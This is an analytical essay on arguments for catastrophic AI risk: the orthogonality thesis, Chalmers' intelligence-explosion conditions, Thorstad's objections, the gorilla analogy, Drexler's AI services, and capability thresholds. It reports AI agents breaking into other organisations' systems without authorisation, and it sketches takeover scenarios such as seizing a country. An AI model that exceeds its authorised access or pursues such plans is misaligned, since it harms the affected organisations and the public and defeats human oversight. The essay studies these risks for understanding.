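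Häggström grants that a superintelligent machine could think about ethics. He imagines a machine that makes paperclips and considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would mean fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. It would switch if that led to more paperclips. In his example, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first one changes its goal, and promises 10^17 paperclips if it does.

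He treats the Go machine the same way. It can consider the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. But if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the thought is false, other things being equal, and a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe false things.

If a machine gave up paperclips because it had found a worthier goal, Häggström argues, then paperclips were never its final goal. He admits that this is somewhat circular. It makes it true by definition that a final goal survives reflection, but leaves open whether any real machine will have a final goal, and it isn't obvious that people have one.

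But Müller and Cannon need a machine that will change its mind in a direction that is safe for us, not just one that can change its mind. Häggström sets out three conditions that would guarantee this: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Even if all three were true, a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for us. Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure, in which case such a machine might turn our bodies into something that feels more of it.

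Great intellectual ability does not guarantee good moral judgment in humans either. Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century, joined the Nazi party in 1933. Müller and Cannon consider a machine that sees what is right but has no motivation to do it. They reply that anyone who relies on this possibility must argue for it, and that the orthogonality thesis would then be unnecessary. That is a fair point about how the argument should be worded, but it doesn't make such a machine any safer.

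This criticism damages the claim that *any* goal can go with *any* level of general intelligence. The risk argument can use the weaker claim that a very capable machine might have goals that are bad for us, but it also has to show that this is likely enough to worry about. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, accuses people who worry about AI of a "switcheroo" in which they defend the thesis as a theoretical possibility, then write as though they had shown that hostile AI was likely. How likely a machine is to end up with harmful goals depends on how people train it and how well they can check the result, so we can't estimate it by analyzing the word "intelligence".

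### A list of abilities in place of intelligence

The argument can avoid the ambiguous word "intelligent" by referring instead to the six tasks that Bostrom used in place of IQ, which include hacking, manipulating people and improving intelligence. It then says that people may build a machine far better than they are at these tasks, that such a machine would have the means to override people, and that skill at these tasks is useful for almost any purpose.

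The list doesn't include a taste for poetry or moral wisdom. Müller and Cannon could object that manipulating people requires understanding what they think is right and wrong. But it's possible to understand people's scruples very well without sharing them, as con artists do.

This version is also easier to check, because we can compare a machine with the best hackers, and separately with the best strategists, without weighting the results to get an overall score. But it needs separate evidence for each ability. A machine that outperformed every human hacker would have one of the six abilities, and the other five might be years away.

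Yudkowsky and Soares keep a single sense of intelligence by defining it as skill at predicting events and steering them, where steering means finding the actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A chess player, for example, predicts the opponent's replies and steers towards checkmate. This is instrumental intelligence, and it is also broad, since the definition covers almost every problem of prediction or steering, from chess to politics. The definition doesn't tie skill at steering to any particular goal, just as two equally good drivers can take the same road to different cities.

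The definition therefore isn't ambiguous, but its breadth makes it harder to meet. A program that excels at Go and does badly at everything else doesn't qualify. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that somebody is likely to build a machine that is ahead on nearly all such problems, and the uneven abilities of current AI systems suggest that this may take much longer than building one that is ahead on some.

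### An explosion without general intelligence

Bostrom replies to the worry about separate abilities that a machine good enough at improving itself could later acquire the other abilities on the list. This is Good's intelligence explosion again, and it seems to bring back the idea of intelligence as a general quantity that grows with each generation of machines.

The philosopher David Chalmers shows how to avoid that in *The Singularity* (2010). He first sets out the explosion with an overall measure of intelligence, then admits that there may be no such measure and restates the argument using two particular abilities. The first, G, is *self-amplifying*, which means that a machine with more of it can build machines with proportionately more of it. He suggests programming ability as G. The second, H, is something we care about, such as the ability to do science. H doesn't have to keep pace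 with G, as long as a large enough rise in G always brings some further rise in H.

Write G(x) for how much of the ability a system x has, and G′(x) for the most that any system built by x could have. Chalmers needs two conditions for G:

- G′(people) > G(people), so people can build something better at G than they are.
- If system a has more G than system b, then G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. That machine has 1.1 times as much G as its makers, so by the second condition it can build one that scores at least 121. The next scores at least 133, and the 49th scores more than a hundred times the human score. If G must grow a thousandfold before H reaches the level that worries us, H reaches that level by the 73rd machine.

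Chalmers also points out that it is enough for machines with a lot of G to be good at *building* machines with a lot of H, even if they don't have much H themselves. He uses happiness as an example. Good designers may be no happier than anyone else, but they might be able to create happy beings. Similarly, a machine that was brilliant at programming but hopeless with people could build one that was good with them. The argument therefore doesn't need abilities to correlate in machines as they do in human test scores.

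It does need a meaningful scale for G, because the second condition compares ratios. Chalmers acknowledges a version of this problem in his first argument, noting that if the explosion occurs on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it doesn't. Programming speed would give meaningful ratios, but a machine that writes the same programs in half the time can't necessarily write better ones.

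The second condition could also be false, since each improvement might be smaller than the last, as in the earlier example of machines whose scores level off. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he thinks one is more likely to fail because people or machines choose not to continue. People might ban the research, or a machine might realise that building its replacement was not in its interest.

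### What Thorstad still disputes

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to assume that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. He denies that we have good reason to expect that rapid, sustained growth would follow. He disputes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the second condition above applied to intelligence.

Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage as a designer let him produce a computer when others produced nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this happened at the very start of the computer age, before researchers had made the easy discoveries, so it isn't evidence of what happens afterward.

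Thorstad's own evidence comes from fields with a longer history. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending vastly more on research, which became 18 times less productive. He thinks a machine would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder whoever works on them.

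He also argues that better hardware brings disappointing returns. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

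Whether progress in chess and Go looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Every 400 rating points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so when ratings rise linearly, the odds rise exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared after Thorstad's paper, has also grown exponentially. This answers his challenge to produce a measure that does so, although exponential growth over a few years is still much less than Chalmers or Bostrom would need. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, is a strong assumption. They add that nobody knows when the usual obstacles will start to slow AI research.

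Thorstad doesn't conclude that AI is harmless, but he says that anyone who argues for catastrophic risk without assuming an intelligence explosion has three further things to explain. The first is why one machine would come to dominate if machines improve slowly enough for rivals and governments to react. The second is how a machine would destroy humanity with ordinary hacking skills, money and influence instead of what Bostrom called "superpowers". Thorstad points here to a growing view that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall short of an existential catastrophe. The third is why people should work on the danger now if it is distant, since precautions designed today may not suit later machines.

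These demands are reasonable for an argument about extinction but too strict for one about catastrophe, since a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be catastrophic even if humanity survived. Slow progress helps only if people use the time. And a machine's lead could come from the number and speed of its copies, even if none of them were cleverer than its predecessors.

### People and the other apes

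Many readers find a comparison with apes more persuasive than a list of premises. Gorillas are much stronger than we are, yet their survival depends on our decisions. Bostrom and Russell both use this example to suggest what might happen to us once something more intelligent than us exists.

The gorilla comparison illustrates the difference between power and ill will. People harmed gorillas to get timber, farmland and meat, not out of malice. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand because other people decided to protect them. In both cases, the outcome depended on human goals and hardly at all on the gorillas' own.

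The comparison is weaker as evidence that greater individual intelligence brings control. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and 70,000 years ago there may have been only a few hundred thousand of them. Their brains have changed little since then, but they took over the planet as they accumulated tools, crops and institutions. A lone person without tools could not overpower a gorilla. The example therefore supports the idea of the collective brain at least as much as the idea that the most intelligent individual gains control.

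Gorillas also didn't design us. People can test a machine before they rely on it, refuse it access to a bank account, or decide not to build it. This gives us an advantage that gorillas lacked, though it shrinks if developers are in a hurry or can't predict what the machine will do.

In the August preprint *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence is such an advantage. He grants that people dominate the planet but argues that we judge success by the things we happen to be good at. He prefers to judge it by how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, sharks for over 400 million and crocodilians for about 250 million, all without anything like general intelligence. Klotz adds that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that uses it.

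His comparison favours the crabs. He compares groups of many species with a single species, but primates as a group have lasted more than 50 million years. He also picks the longest survivors from an enormous number of unintelligent lineages, most of which died out. Humans are the only known example of a species this intelligent, so nobody can work out how long such species usually last.

Even if Klotz is right, he is answering a different question, because a species may dominate others and still not last long. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years, but drug companies still collect their blood to test vaccines for contamination. If machines treated us similarly and then destroyed themselves a few centuries later, that would be little comfort to us. His argument does add a reason to worry that doesn't depend on mismatched goals. He thinks even a machine that shared our values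 would inherit our tendency to create threats to ourselves.

### Many services in place of one mind

The argument so far assumes that the dangerous abilities belong to a single agent with goals of its own. Eric Drexler questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects companies to automate intellectual work one task at a time, including the tasks involved in developing AI. Progress could then speed up enormously without any machine rewriting itself.

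The result would be a large collection of AI services. To develop a vaccine, a laboratory might use one service to propose molecules, another to look for side effects and a third to plan the manufacturing. Each would do a limited job on a limited budget, deliver its result and stop. One service would build new services on request, so the collection as a whole could learn to do anything a superintelligence could. But no service would need a goal beyond its own job, so steps 2 and 3 of the argument would not apply to any of them.

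This shows that superhuman ability in every field doesn't require a superhuman agent, but it doesn't show that people would be content with services. Chalmers had already considered machines that answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no goals of their own. He thought they might be a useful first step, but that the arrangement would probably be unstable because somebody would eventually build an autonomous machine.

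Developments since then favour Chalmers on this point. Many customers want a system that finishes the whole job without asking them at every stage, and AI companies now sell agents that work towards a goal through many steps. The systems are also less specialised than in Drexler's picture, since one language model may draft contracts, write programs and plan experiments. But Drexler was right that much AI work consists of limited jobs, and companies can still choose to keep those jobs limited where an agent would be dangerous.

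A world of services would have dangers too, because a service that does whatever its customers ask will also help criminals. Müller and Cannon doubt the standard argument, but they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly, and say that this may amount to a catastrophic risk.

### Danger from an uneven system

A machine doesn't have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. If it is far better than people at computer security, it could attack a power station even if it is bad at comedy or childcare. AI agents don't need to be superintelligent to break into computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

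How much a machine's weaknesses limit it depends on the kind of catastrophe. Suppose that seizing control of a country requires success at five separate tasks, each with an independent chance of success. A system with an 80 per cent chance at each would succeed about 33 per cent of the time. A more uneven system, certain to succeed at two but with only a 20 per cent chance at each of the other three, would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. For a plan like this, being fairly good at everything matters more than excelling at a few things. The uneven system would have a much better chance with an attack that required only one of the abilities it excels at.

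People can also make up for what a machine lacks. If human accomplices raised the uneven system's chances at its three weak points from 20 to 80 per cent, its overall chance of success would rise to about 51 per cent. They would also supply the goals, so this version of the danger doesn't depend on the machine having its own goals or on the orthogonality thesis.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement and the AI companies' own safety rules set very different thresholds. The Statement's ban would apply only to AI that is much better than people at essentially everything. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only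 a general aim. The framework requires safeguards for a model at that level while the company is still developing it.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, as *Path to Astra* explains. Astra did not have to outperform anyone at medicine, teaching or diplomacy to receive this designation, so a rule that used only the Statement's criterion might not have applied to the model.

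Thresholds for single fields also have gaps. A system could stay just below the threshold in each field and still be dangerous, like the one with an 80 per cent chance at all five tasks. Developers can set thresholds only for dangers they have thought of, while a rule about all-round ability at least covers dangers that nobody has listed. Developers also mostly set and test these thresholds themselves.

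Costs matter too, because many people may soon be able to cross a threshold that one company crosses today. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. If this continued, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Far more people could then afford to use the machine, even though it would be no more intelligent.

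The Statement would ban *development*, so it is meant to take effect before a superintelligence exists. But regulators would have to judge in advance which projects were heading for one, and a developer could always point to something that its next model would do badly. If regulators waited until a model had passed people in every field, the ban would not take effect until AI had passed people in the last one. In the earlier invented example, AI overtook people on the second test almost eight years after the first, so a rule that required both would have left the first ability unregulated for all of that time.
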